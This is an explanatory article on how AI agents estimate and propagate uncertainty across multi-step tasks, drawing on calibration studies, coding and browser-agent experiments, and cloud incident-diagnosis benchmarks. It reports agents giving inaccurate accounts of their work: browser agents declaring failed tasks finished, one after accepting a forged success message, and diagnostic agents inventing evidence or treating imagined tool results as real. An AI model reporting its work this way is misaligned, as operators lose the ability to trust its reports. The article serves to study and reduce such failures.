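An agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right would finish a 20-step task only about 36% of the time, assuming that the steps succeed or fail independently and that the agent cannot repair a failed step. Without independence, perfectly calibrated 95% confidence at each step is compatible with a wide range of results. The agent succeeds 95% of the time if all the failures fall in the same 5% of runs, but never succeeds if every run has exactly one failure and those failures are spread evenly across the steps.

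Lin and colleagues use two steps and one flip of a fair coin to show that multiplying calibrated step confidences can give the wrong confidence for the whole task. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 in each step is perfectly calibrated. The product is 1/4, but the task succeeds half the time. If step one succeeds only on heads and step two only on tails, the step confidences are still perfectly calibrated and the product is still 1/4, but the task never succeeds.

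For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ between their outcomes, the exact formula is:

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

For the coin, this is 1/4 + ρ/4, which gives 1/2 when ρ = 1 and 0 when ρ = −1.

Correlation in real tasks is usually less extreme. Suppose the shop's agent has an 80% chance of reading a log correctly and an 80% overall chance of choosing the right fix. It chooses the right fix 95% of the time after a correct reading but only 20% of the time after a wrong one, a correlation of ρ = 0.75. Multiplying the two 80% figures gives 64%, but the real chance of getting both right is 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%, because the failures tend to occur together.

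Overconfidence has the opposite effect. If the agent's true success rate is 95% per step but it estimates 97%, the product over 20 independent steps rises from 36% to 54%. Lin and colleagues measured both effects by giving the 2024 model Qwen2.5-32B chains of four questions. For arithmetic problems answered in one conversation, the product of the model's stated confidences averaged 84%. The product of its actual success rates was 37%, and it got all four right 42% of the time. Overconfidence raised the estimate by 47 percentage points, while correlation between the answers raised the actual success rate by only five. The questions didn't depend on each other, so the experiment probably understates correlation in tasks where each step uses the previous step's result.

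The correct product uses the chance that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, as in the 0.8 × 0.95 above. But an agent often doesn't know whether its earlier steps succeeded. These chances are also hard to learn from data, because fewer trajectories reach each later step without an error. If the agent can retry a failed query, the task can still succeed after a step fails, so even this product isn't the chance that the task succeeds.

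### Carrying doubt from one step to the next

Propagation methods try to model how a problem at one step affects the rest of the task. Lin and colleagues describe one, SAUP, that multiplies each step's uncertainty score by a weight for how much the step matters in its situation, then adds up the results to give a risk score for the trajectory. Uncertainty about how to read the error log would count for more than uncertainty about how to format the final message. Learning the weights requires examples in which someone has labelled the situation at each step, and many agents' records lack these labels.

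UProp, another method in the survey, samples alternative decisions at each step, measures how much the choice of action depends on things the model doesn't know, and adds up these amounts over the trajectory. This can show which decisions were most uncertain, but the sampling takes a lot of computation. A Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of connected events, can instead estimate which stage of the work is likely to be faulty. An operator trying to repair a failed trajectory may find this more helpful than a single score.

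Tran-Truong and Le, whose method Lin and colleagues also review, treat the agent as moving between a few states until it succeeds or fails. Suppose that at each step an agent that is on track has a 10% chance of finishing successfully, a 10% chance of becoming confused and an 80% chance of staying on track. A confused agent has a 10% chance of getting back on track, a 20% chance of failing and a 70% chance of staying confused. If r is the chance of eventual success from each state, then:

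r(on track) = 0.1 + 0.8 r(on track) + 0.1 r(confused)

r(confused) = 0.1 r(on track) + 0.7 r(confused)

The solution is a 60% chance of success for an agent that is on track and 20% for a confused one. Unlike simply multiplying the confidences of each step, this method allows for recovery. But its answer depends on which states are chosen and on the assumption that an agent's next move depends only on its present state. An agent that has been confused for ten steps may well have worse prospects than one that has just become confused.

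### Fitting a calibrator to whole trajectories

A calibrator learns from finished trajectories how signals along the way relate to success. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, built one that needs only a few hundred examples. It takes the token probabilities from every step and reduces them to 48 features. Some describe how confidence changes between steps, and others how unstable it is within a step. The rest cover the first and last steps and the general shape of the trajectory, such as its length. Logistic regression then gives each feature a weight and turns the total into a probability:

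confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of features, w is their weights and b is a constant. One version sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The table compares this version with asking the model to state its confidence as a number, on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very difficult expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam).

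| Test | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, calibrator | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The last row shows a large gain in calibration but a small one in discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The older models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, got most of the expert questions wrong, so a calibrator could greatly improve calibration just by learning to give low confidence scores.

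A calibrator can also fail when the task changes. One that Zhang and colleagues trained on SimpleQA worked well on another set of factual questions, with an ECE of 0.070, but had an ECE of 0.304 on GPQA. One trained on multiple-choice questions had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam. Training on seven datasets together helped. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks that was not among the seven, this calibrator had a lower ECE than one trained on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), but also a lower AUROC (0.647 against 0.686).

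This is a problem for outages, because a calibrator trained on last year's incidents has data only on last year's causes. The method also needs token probabilities, and the published version scores a trajectory after it finishes. Zhang and colleagues suggest applying the same features to unfinished trajectories, which is what an operator would need during an incident.

### How confidence drifts during a task

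A single calibration score for a whole set of trajectories can hide large errors at particular steps. Lin and colleagues tested this with an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B, which answered 300 questions that required facts from more than one encyclopedia article. The agent had up to six steps per question, and at each step it could search for an article or give its answer. It also stated the probability that its final answer would be right.

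This gave 954 checkpoints, each with a forecast and the eventual outcome. Lin and colleagues calculated the ECE over all the checkpoints together, which they call the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, and got 0.125. They also calculated the signed gap at each step, which is the average forecast minus the success rate of the trajectories that reached that step. A positive gap means overconfidence.

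| Step | Signed gap | Gap after recalibration | Average forecast | Success rate | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.166 | −0.072 | 49% | 66% | 300 |
| 2 | −0.025 | −0.027 | 63% | 66% | 299 |
| 3 | +0.163 | +0.014 | 84% | 68% | 256 |
| 4 | +0.278 | +0.263 | 62% | 35% | 55 |
| 5 | +0.283 | +0.316 | 56% | 28% | 29 |
| 6 | +0.320 | +0.414 | 45% | 13% | 15 |

The agent was underconfident at the start and overconfident at the end. Across all 954 checkpoints, its average confidence differed from its success rate by only about one percentage point, because the early and late errors canceled out. Its confidence fell after step 3, but its success rate fell faster. Most trajectories ended at step 3, and those that continued tended to involve questions the agent was struggling with.

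Recalibration lowered the overall error but did not correct the forecasts at later steps. Lin and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each stated number with the success rate seen at that level in other trajectories, without changing the order of the forecasts. The overall error fell to 0.028, which looks almost perfect, but the gap between the average forecast and the success rate at step 6 grew from 0.320 to 0.414. The correction does not use the step number, and the average forecast was similar at step 1 (49%) and step 6 (45%), so it treated the two steps much the same even though their success rates were 66% and 13%. Only 15 trajectories reached step 6, so the exact size of the gap there is uncertain.

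Lin and colleagues repeated the test in August 2026 with a much newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It answered 72% of the same questions correctly, compared with 66% for the earlier model, but its overall calibration error was twice as large, at 0.248. It was overconfident at every step, by 0.245 in the early steps and 0.608 in the late ones, though the late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints.

### Household tasks of up to 50 steps

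Question-answering trajectories are short, so Lin and colleagues also used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent had up to 50 steps to complete a task. An expert planning program could calculate how many more steps the task needed from any position, so they could label a step as wrong if it took the agent further from the goal. They tested two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and the older Llama-3.1-8B from 2024.

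| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 512 | 416 |
| Success rate | 51% | 32% |
| Signed gap, steps 1–10 | −0.117 | +0.301 |
| Signed gap, steps 41–50 | +0.420 | +0.832 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| AUROC of step number alone | 0.755 | 0.768 |

Both models were again far too confident late in the task. The number of steps taken predicted success much better than the models' stated confidence did, because successful attempts usually finished early. Llama's stated confidence was worse than chance at separating successes from failures, since trajectories with higher confidence were more likely to fail. Recalibration reduced Llama's calibration error to less than 0.001 but left its AUROC at 0.498, because the recalibrated forecasts were all roughly the same low number.

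The models were underconfident that individual steps were right throughout the task, even as they became overconfident about the whole task. An operator therefore cannot infer from one kind of confidence whether the other is reliable.

These trajectories also showed a correlation between steps that was mostly absent from the question chains. For Qwen, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of making no wrong step, but the actual figure was 62%.

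In attempts that contained an error, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both models stated about 85% confidence in the action that turned out to be wrong. In around six out of ten of these attempts, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, measured by the steps remaining, but only 10% of Qwen's attempts and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage. Harder tasks may also cause both more errors and more failures, so the first error may not fully explain the low success rates. Either way, a warning near step 50 leaves little time to act on it.

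### Coding agents that predict their own success

Larger commercial models have similar problems with software tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent must make substantial changes to real software projects. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy, which could read the project files but not run the code, estimated the chance of success.

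| Model | Actual success | Estimate 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | After reviewing the finished change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The models' estimates fell during the work, but for each model they differed by no more than five percentage points between attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the models could foresee failure. An operator who stepped in whenever confidence fell would have interrupted successful attempts about as often as failing ones.

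Confidence then jumped when the models reviewed the finished change. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. Estimates made before work began tended to separate successes from failures slightly better than these reviews (for Claude, an AUROC of 0.64 against 0.55), but the differences could be due to chance.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. In one task, the agent had to make a search program return an extra identifier. It added the identifier to a list of requested fields, but the change failed. An ordinary reviewer had given the change an 85% chance of being right. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later part of the program would drop the identifier from the results, and gave the change a 25% chance.

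Across all the tasks, the bug-hunting prompt reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at roughly twice the cost. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount whether the code was right or wrong, so a simple statistical correction would have done better. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell further when the code was wrong, which suggests that these reviewers found real faults, although the sample was too small to be sure.

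Using different models did not solve the problem either. Before the work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

Agents may also judge their own work poorly as they go. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models for a new confidence estimate after every tool call on 499 software tasks. All were overconfident, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, by contrast, Claude Opus's estimates fell. The tasks and models were different, and a model may also judge a plan it is carrying out more leniently than a record it is reading, though neither experiment isolates that explanation. Models that reason at length before answering predicted their success no better than models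 that don't.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine programming jobs, chosen so that it could do about half of them, and told it the result of each job it took. Some models became less overconfident as they experienced failures, but by the ninth job all of them still expected to succeed more than half the time.

### Search results and code results

The tools an agent uses may also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared web search with a code interpreter, which runs programs and returns the result. They tested a small older model, Qwen2.5-3B, without a tool, with instructions to use one, and after training to use one. They then averaged the model's stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

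| Questions | No tool | Told to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, with search (HotpotQA) | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Factual, with search (NQ) | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Mathematics, with code (MATH-500) | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| Mathematics, with code (AIME 2024) | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that search returns noisy material that the model treats as support, while running code gives definite feedback. But search was tested only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the subject could explain part of the difference. Even with code, the trained model's stated confidence in its wrong answers on MATH-500 was still 89%.

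An agent can also mistake a tool's reply for proof that an action worked. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) changed what agents encountered while using websites. Four of six agents that read pages as text declared nearly every altered task finished, but between 54% and 85% of those tasks had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of the tasks finished, and 55% and 58% of those had failed, respectively. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so failure rates on ordinary websites may be much lower.

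In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. It submitted the request, received a forged success message, and declared the task finished at step 5 without checking whether the order's status had changed.

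## Recognising an unfamiliar pattern: evidence from cloud failures

An agent's confidence in a diagnosis does not reliably show whether the problem is familiar. Suppose that half of the shop's past login failures came from an expired security certificate and half from a full disk. At the next failure, an agent that gives each cause 50% has low confidence, but it knows the possible causes and which check will tell them apart. On the night of the shortened wait, the same agent might be 90% confident of a database fault because slow database answers have always meant one before, even though those past cases no longer apply.

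Cloud services are a good place to study this because engineers can break a test system on purpose and know the cause. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 754 such faults of 57 types in two demonstration systems, an online shop with 11 services (OnlineBoutique) and a ticket-booking system with 41 (TrainTicket). Agents then investigated the recordings with an engineer's usual diagnostic tools. Joint accuracy is the share of cases in which an agent correctly named both the faulty component and the type of fault.

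On TrainTicket, the older model GPT-5 had a joint accuracy of 88% on easy faults, 89% on medium ones and 0% on hard ones. The hard faults slowed the system down, but its programs could still appear healthy. If GPT-5 had learned from the easy and medium faults to state 88% confidence, it would have looked well calibrated on those faults but would have stated the same confidence in a wrong answer on every hard one.

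### Symptoms far from the fault

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated causal chain that an operator could have acted on. In the paper's example, a new release of a payment program keeps too much in memory. Payments slow down, and retries add load until an alarm goes off. Restarting a program may help for a while, but only withdrawing the release removes the cause.

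In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) mapped by hand how each fault had spread, then analysed 5,000 trajectories from ten combinations of model and agent design. Agents were less accurate when the fault had spread through a longer chain of services. Even when they named the right source, they were worse at reconstructing how the fault passed between services than at listing the services it reached. One agent reached the faulty service but didn't read its measurements, then returned to the service showing the symptom and blamed that instead.

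An agent that names the right service may therefore still not understand the failure. Lu and colleagues cite similar results from another benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0, where 76.0% of agents identified a correct faulty service but only 61.5% followed a verified path from it to the symptoms.

### Departures from normal

The simplest warning sign is a measurement outside its usual range. A common rule raises an alert when a reading is more than three standard deviations from its average. If the shop's database normally answers in 0.20 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.03, the upper limit is:

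0.20 + 3 × 0.03 = 0.29 seconds

The evening's 0.6 seconds is far above this. But even if readings follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of normal ones fall outside the limits. A system that checks 1,000 measurements a minute would raise nearly three false alerts a minute, many more than an operator could read.

Abnormal readings also don't show where the trouble started. Zhao and colleagues point out that retries and queues can make a service affected by a fault look more abnormal than the one that caused it. At the shop, the database and the login program would look worse than the checkout program. Unusual readings can also have a familiar explanation, such as the traffic on the first day of a sale.

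Missing logs can also be a departure from normal behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that agents sometimes treated a failed component's missing logs as a lack of evidence, when they were in fact a clue.

### Sources that contradict each other

Suppose the database's monitor shows every query succeeding, while the checkout program's log shows the same queries failing. Both records are accurate, because each result arrives just after the checkout program stops waiting. No fault inside the database would explain both records, so the contradiction is a good reason to doubt the agent's 90% confidence that the database is at fault. It also points to the cause, since the two programs must have different limits on how long a query may take.

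Some contradictions come from the measurements. Zhao and colleagues list clocks that disagree, missing logs, and monitoring that samples only some requests. An agent can also create a contradiction. Wang and colleagues describe agents that tested a connection on the wrong port (a numbered entry point to a program) and, when it failed, took the failure as a symptom of the incident. It makes sense for an agent to repeat the check, or try another source, before raising a flag.

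### Too few explanations, or too many

An agent can compare each symptom with each possible cause to find symptoms that remain unexplained. If a database fault explains the slow answers but not the successful queries, the list of causes may be incomplete. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to report each alert as explained or unexplained. But the baseline agent's instructions also prohibited leaving any alert unexplained, which discourages the agent from admitting that something doesn't fit.

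Benchmarks can also discourage agents from recognising an unfamiliar pattern. *Cloud-OpsBench* gives agents a list of permitted components and fault types, so the right answer is always on the list. It tests whether an agent can choose among known causes, but provides little evidence of whether the agent would notice an unknown one.

The opposite problem is that several causes explain the symptoms equally well. On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of cases but had a joint accuracy of only 68%, partly because different faults in one component can look alike. For example, a program may be overloaded because of outside pressure on its processor or because of a mistake in its code. Bayes' rule shows why more of the same evidence doesn't help:

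new odds of A over B = old odds × (probability of the evidence under A / probability of the evidence under B)

If both causes would produce a processor alert 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, and neither one alert nor ten more of the same kind would change the odds. Reading the source code could distinguish the two causes, because a coding mistake should be visible there.

### Evidence that the agent never collected

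A diagnosis can also be right without the agent having confirmed it. Wang and colleagues call an investigation closed when the agent has collected every fact needed to connect the symptom to the cause. In one OnlineBoutique fault, the currency service stopped working because the system was sending its requests only to programs with two particular labels, and the currency programs had only one of them. The facts needed for closure were:

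M₁ and [M₄ or (M₂ and M₃)]

M₁ is the fact that the service has no programs to send requests to. M₂ is the pair of labels the service looks for, M₃ is the labels the programs actually have, and M₄ is a configuration file that shows both sets of labels. An agent that finds M₁ and M₂ can guess that the labels don't match but hasn't checked. It gets 0.75 for partial coverage and zero for closure.

Among eleven models, GLM-5.1 had the best joint accuracy on OnlineBoutique (0.78) and GPT-5 had the best on TrainTicket (0.68). But GPT-5 was right without closure, meaning that its correct diagnosis was unconfirmed, in 33.1% of all OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of all TrainTicket cases. That is nearly half of its correct diagnoses. The last two columns below are calculated from the published shares.

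| Model and system | Joint accuracy | Right without closure, share of all cases | Accuracy when closed | Accuracy when not closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 68% | 33.1% | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 68% | 29.4% | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | 42% | 9.2% | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket | 25% | 3.9% | 54% | 6% |

Closed investigations were much more likely to be right, which suggests that missing evidence is a useful warning sign. The table probably overstates how useful this sign would be in practice, because the benchmark checks for the evidence behind the true cause, and an agent pursuing the wrong cause will often miss that evidence. During a real incident, an agent can only list what would confirm the cause it suspects. Qwen3-14B's results also show that an agent can collect all the right evidence and still misread it.

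To check whether the missing evidence mattered, Wang and colleagues examined 100 correct but unclosed investigations by three models. In 73%, the agent stopped at an informative error message without tracing its source. In 22%, the evidence still fitted other causes and the agent guessed. In the remaining 5%, the agent had established the cause in a valid way that the benchmark didn't recognise.

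In one case, an agent correctly blamed a product catalogue's slow responses on an artificial delay in the catalogue's code. It had seen response times rise from about 2 milliseconds to 4,000, but it never opened the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds. The same guess would have been wrong if a slow network had caused the slow responses.

A correct answer is good enough when the fix takes little effort and is easy to reverse. But an operator learns only afterwards whether the answer was correct, and in an unfamiliar case an error message may not have its usual cause.

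Agents can be made to check more. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, and again in the coding tool Codex. On TrainTicket, Codex raised closure from 38% to 81% and joint accuracy from 55% to 67%, but used about 60% more computation. Extra steps alone don't guarantee higher closure. The small model Qwen3-8B averaged almost 16 steps on OnlineBoutique, but 45% of its tool calls repeated earlier ones and it reached closure in only 19% of cases.

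Lu and colleagues tested a more direct remedy. They added one component to keep the agent's reasoning tied to evidence and another to verify its diagnosis. Accuracy rose in every configuration they tried, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

### When the report is vague

*Cloud-OpsBench* uses one fault at a time and guarantees that the necessary evidence is available. *ORCA-Bench*, by Gong, Choi and colleagues, gives agents less help in its 1,079 on-call tasks. The agents investigated a running online shop made up of 19 services, with access to its source code and more than 50 gigabytes of monitoring data. Some tasks had several overlapping faults, and others had none, to test whether an agent would recognise that nothing was wrong.

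Of the five leading models tested, the strongest found every root cause in only 25.3% of medium-difficulty incidents. When the initial report was as vague as "users are reporting site issues", the best accuracy was 10%. The weakest model proposed an implausible cause in roughly 40% of investigations. Agents often mistook the most visible symptom for the cause. Each model scored 9 to 16 percentage points lower without the source code.

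The gap between 25.3% and the 78% in *Cloud-OpsBench* suggests that agents do much better when somebody has already narrowed the problem down, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and scoring differ. Gong and colleagues argue that accuracy in real companies is probably lower still, since real systems are larger and change constantly. But their agents started with no knowledge of the system's history, which a company could supply. Traversal, the company behind the benchmark, sells a product for this kind of work, so it has an interest in showing that general-purpose models fall short.

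### Reasoning failures behind wrong diagnoses

Missing evidence can't explain all of these errors. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) gave six open-weight models the alerts from each fault at the start, and either a map of the system or tools to explore it. But the best model had the right cause among its top three suggestions in at most 36% of cases on one system and 9% on a harder one. The paper sorted the reasoning failures into 16 types.

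| Group | Failures |
|---|---|
| General reasoning | Inventing evidence; getting events in the wrong order; claiming unsupported causes; relying on weak evidence; anchoring on one hypothesis; using invalid logic; contradicting itself |
| Diagnosis | Misreading a measurement; blaming the component that reports a symptom; blaming one copy of a program without evidence that singles it out; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
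| Procedure | Not updating a belief; treating imagined tool results as real; speculating at length; repeating steps without progress; making arithmetic errors |

GPT-5 labelled 3,073 of the trajectories, and two researchers who reviewed 30 of them largely agreed with its labels. Four failures were most clearly associated with wrong answers: anchoring, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily and not updating beliefs. When one of these was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. Hard cases may cause both the failure and the wrong answer, so preventing the failure might help less than this association suggests. The models tested were also small or old by late 2026 standards.

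Still, software can detect signs of some of these failures while the agent works. It can count repeated queries, or compare the agent's current diagnosis with its first one and check what evidence the agent has found against it. An agent that has kept the same diagnosis since step two despite contrary evidence has reason to flag the case, even if its stated confidence is 90%.

Because Riddell and colleagues required three hypotheses every time, models often added weak ones to fill the list when they had only one or two strong candidates. An operator who always asks for three causes may get the same kind of filler.

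### Keeping a belief for each component

Jha and colleagues tried to make changes of mind part of the method. Their system, EoG, works through a dependency graph, a map of which components rely on which. A language model examines one component at a time and gives it one of four labels:

- **Healthy:** it is working normally.
- **Origin:** something changed in it that explains the incident.
- **Symptom:** it is failing because of another component.
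- **Defer:** the evidence is inconclusive.

An ordinary program, called the controller, selects which component to examine next and keeps a record of the labels. When a label changes, the controller sends the change to the neighbouring components and puts them back in the queue. EoG is based on belief propagation, which passes probabilities through a network, but it passes labels and written evidence instead.

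In the paper's example, a flash sale sends extra traffic from a website's front page through a gateway and a processing service to a database, which runs out of memory. The first alert comes from the gateway. The agent follows the errors to the database and labels it the origin, since running out of memory is a classic root cause. When it checks the database again, it finds that requests from the processing service are 30% above normal, so it changes the label to symptom. It then traces the extra traffic back through the processing service, where traffic is up 25%, and the gateway, where it is up 20%, to the front page, where it finds the sale. Restarting the database would have helped only until its memory filled again.

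Jha and colleagues tested this on 35 simulated incidents, running each one three times. The F1 scores below are for identifying the right components in most of the runs. F1 combines the share of true causes that the agent found with the share of the causes it named that were correct.

| Model | ReAct baseline | EoG | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.6 | 86.1 | 10.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7 | 79.4 | 13.9 |
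| Kimi K2 | 28.6 | 83.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3 | 92.1 | 1.2 |

The sevenfold gain that Jha and colleagues report is an average ratio, and it depends heavily on two models that did very badly without EoG. The strongest baseline improved by about a quarter.

Most of the gain came from searching the graph systematically. With the label updates switched off, GPT-5.1 still found 82.9% of the causes in most runs, compared with 88.6% with them on. The updates helped weaker models more. Given only a description of the procedure, a ReAct agent using GPT-5.1 found 2.9% of the causes, and agents using two other models found none, so the separate controller seems to matter.

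EoG can also signal when it can't interpret the evidence. If a component's label keeps switching, the controller sets it to "defer" to flag the conflicting evidence. If no component qualifies as an origin, the system ranks the candidates and reports its uncertainty to the operator.

The method looks for a change only within a chosen period around the alerts, so it could miss a setting that someone edited weeks earlier and that caused trouble only when traffic grew. It also needs some recorded trace of each connection between components.

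### Confidence from similar past incidents

An earlier approach judged a diagnosis by how well past incidents supported it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*, developed it at Microsoft, where GPT-4's suggested causes for cloud incidents were right only 43.4% of the time. For each new incident, a search program found about 15 past incidents with similar descriptions. GPT-4 then answered two questions:

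1. Do these past incidents provide enough evidence to judge the new one?
2. How plausible is the suggested cause in light of them?

GPT-4 wrote several analyses for each question and scored each one repeatedly. For example, if 14 of 20 answers to the first question were yes, the evidence score would be 0.70. A final step converted the two scores into a confidence estimate, using 2,000 incidents with known causes.

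The expected calibration error for GPT-4's suggestions fell from 0.261 with the plausibility score alone to 0.082. The conference version, *LM-PACE* (2024), gives this as 31% of the baseline. Its dataset has over 100,000 incidents, most of them used as the library of past cases and 3,000 as the test set. GPT-4 also labelled the suggestions right or wrong by comparing them with the engineers' findings. People checked the suggestions assigned at least 80% confidence and found 86% of them clearly similar to the real cause.

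The method is weakest when no similar incident exists. The search ranks past incidents by similarity and returns as many as fit in a fixed amount of space, even if none are relevant. The evidence score is meant to detect this. When that score was low, GPT-4 tended to overrate wrong causes and underrate right ones, so the plausibility score became a poor guide. The final step can lower the confidence, which warns the engineer, but it can't restore the ability to tell right causes from wrong ones.

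A misleading resemblance to past incidents is more dangerous, because it may make the agent confident for the wrong reason. An incident can share its description with 15 past ones and still have a new cause. Zhang and colleagues do not report calibration error separately for incidents without a true precedent, and an average over 3,000 mostly ordinary cases could hide a large error on those incidents.

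*Cloud-OpsBench* offers some evidence that a fault's resemblance to earlier ones can mislead a model. When Wang and colleagues gave three models successful investigations of faults with similar symptoms, average joint accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on OnlineBoutique but fell from 58% to 56% on TrainTicket. They suggest that a retrieved case may have a different cause and leave out checks that the new fault needs.

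### What to attach to a flag

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 22 agents that investigate cloud failures, and only two could change the service they were investigating. The others could only provide information to a person. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an agent keep three things separate: the facts it has observed, with their source and time; the inferences it has drawn, with their uncertainty; and the probes that would distinguish between competing explanations.

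The failures above suggest some additions. For the shop's outage, a useful flag could include the following.

| What to attach | Example |
|---|---|
| The sign of unfamiliarity | The database reports success for queries that the checkout program reports as failed |
| Observed facts | Database answers have taken 0.6 seconds since 18:05, according to the database log |
| Causes still possible | A network delay, or a change in a program that uses the database |
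| What the leading cause leaves unexplained | A network delay doesn't explain why the database's own log shows slow answers |
| Evidence not collected | Recent edits to the checkout program, because the agent can't open the record of changes |
| A check that would separate the causes | Compare the checkout program's time limit with the database's answer time |
| The closest past incident, and how it differs | A full disk slowed the database in March, but tonight the disk is half empty |

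The agent can also state its confidence in the most likely cause and how many comparable cases that confidence is based on. 70% confidence based on 200 similar outages deserves more trust than 70% based on three loose matches.

The reason for a gap in the evidence also matters. Jha and colleagues distinguish missing evidence from available evidence that the model can't interpret. If nobody recorded the database's answer times, the operator may need to turn on more monitoring. If the agent has the times but can't tell what they mean, it needs help from someone who knows the database. An agent can't always tell which problem it has, so it should also list the records it read but found nothing in.

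## Choosing whether to act, probe, ask or hand over

An agent that has a likely cause for an outage can act on it at once, probe first, ask the operator a question and then carry on, or hand over the decision. The best choice depends on how likely a mistake is, how much harm it would do, and how much each alternative would reduce its likelihood. The simplest decision rules use only the first two factors. More general rules also include who else could decide, what a question would reveal, and whether stepping in can still change the outcome.

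### Chow's rule

In the rule that Chow published in 1970, there are only two choices, to answer or to abstain. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining always costs λ. If the best answer has probability p, giving it costs 1 − p on average, so abstaining is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than λ:

abstain if p < 1 − λ

For example, if a wrong restart costs the shop 100 and stopping costs 15, then λ is 15/100 = 0.15 and the agent should restart only if it is at least 85% sure. As Lin and colleagues point out, the threshold depends on the costs and not on the model. A better model would reach the same threshold more often. If some mistakes cost more than others, the agent can compare its expected loss with the cost of abstaining. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives this general form.

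The agent needs to know which side of the threshold its probability is on, but not the exact figure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision because both are above 80%. But if the agent states 90% when it is right only 70% of the time, it will restart at an expected loss of 30 when stopping would have lost 15. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and cites studies in which thresholds based on measured error rates did better on real data.

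### Handing over to somebody better placed

Chow's rule gives abstaining a fixed cost, but when an agent hands over, somebody else has to decide and may also be wrong. Learning to defer includes that person's expected mistakes:

hand over if the agent's expected loss > the person's expected loss + the cost of asking

Suppose a mistake means a loss of 100, asking the engineer on call means a loss of 10, and the agent is 60% sure of its diagnosis. The agent's expected loss from acting alone is 40. If the engineer would be right 95% of the time, handing over has an expected loss of 10 + 5 = 15, so the agent should hand over. If the fault is new to the engineer too, and they would be right only 65% of the time, the expected loss from handing over rises to 10 + 35 = 45, and the agent should keep the decision. Low confidence alone is therefore not enough reason to hand over. An agent that is 88%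 sure should still hand over to somebody who would be right 99% of the time, because the expected loss is 11 instead of 12.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives the same comparison for a model that can pass a case to a second model. It also shows that a wrong decision about deferring does more harm when the two models' error rates are further apart, so the choice matters little when the rates are close.

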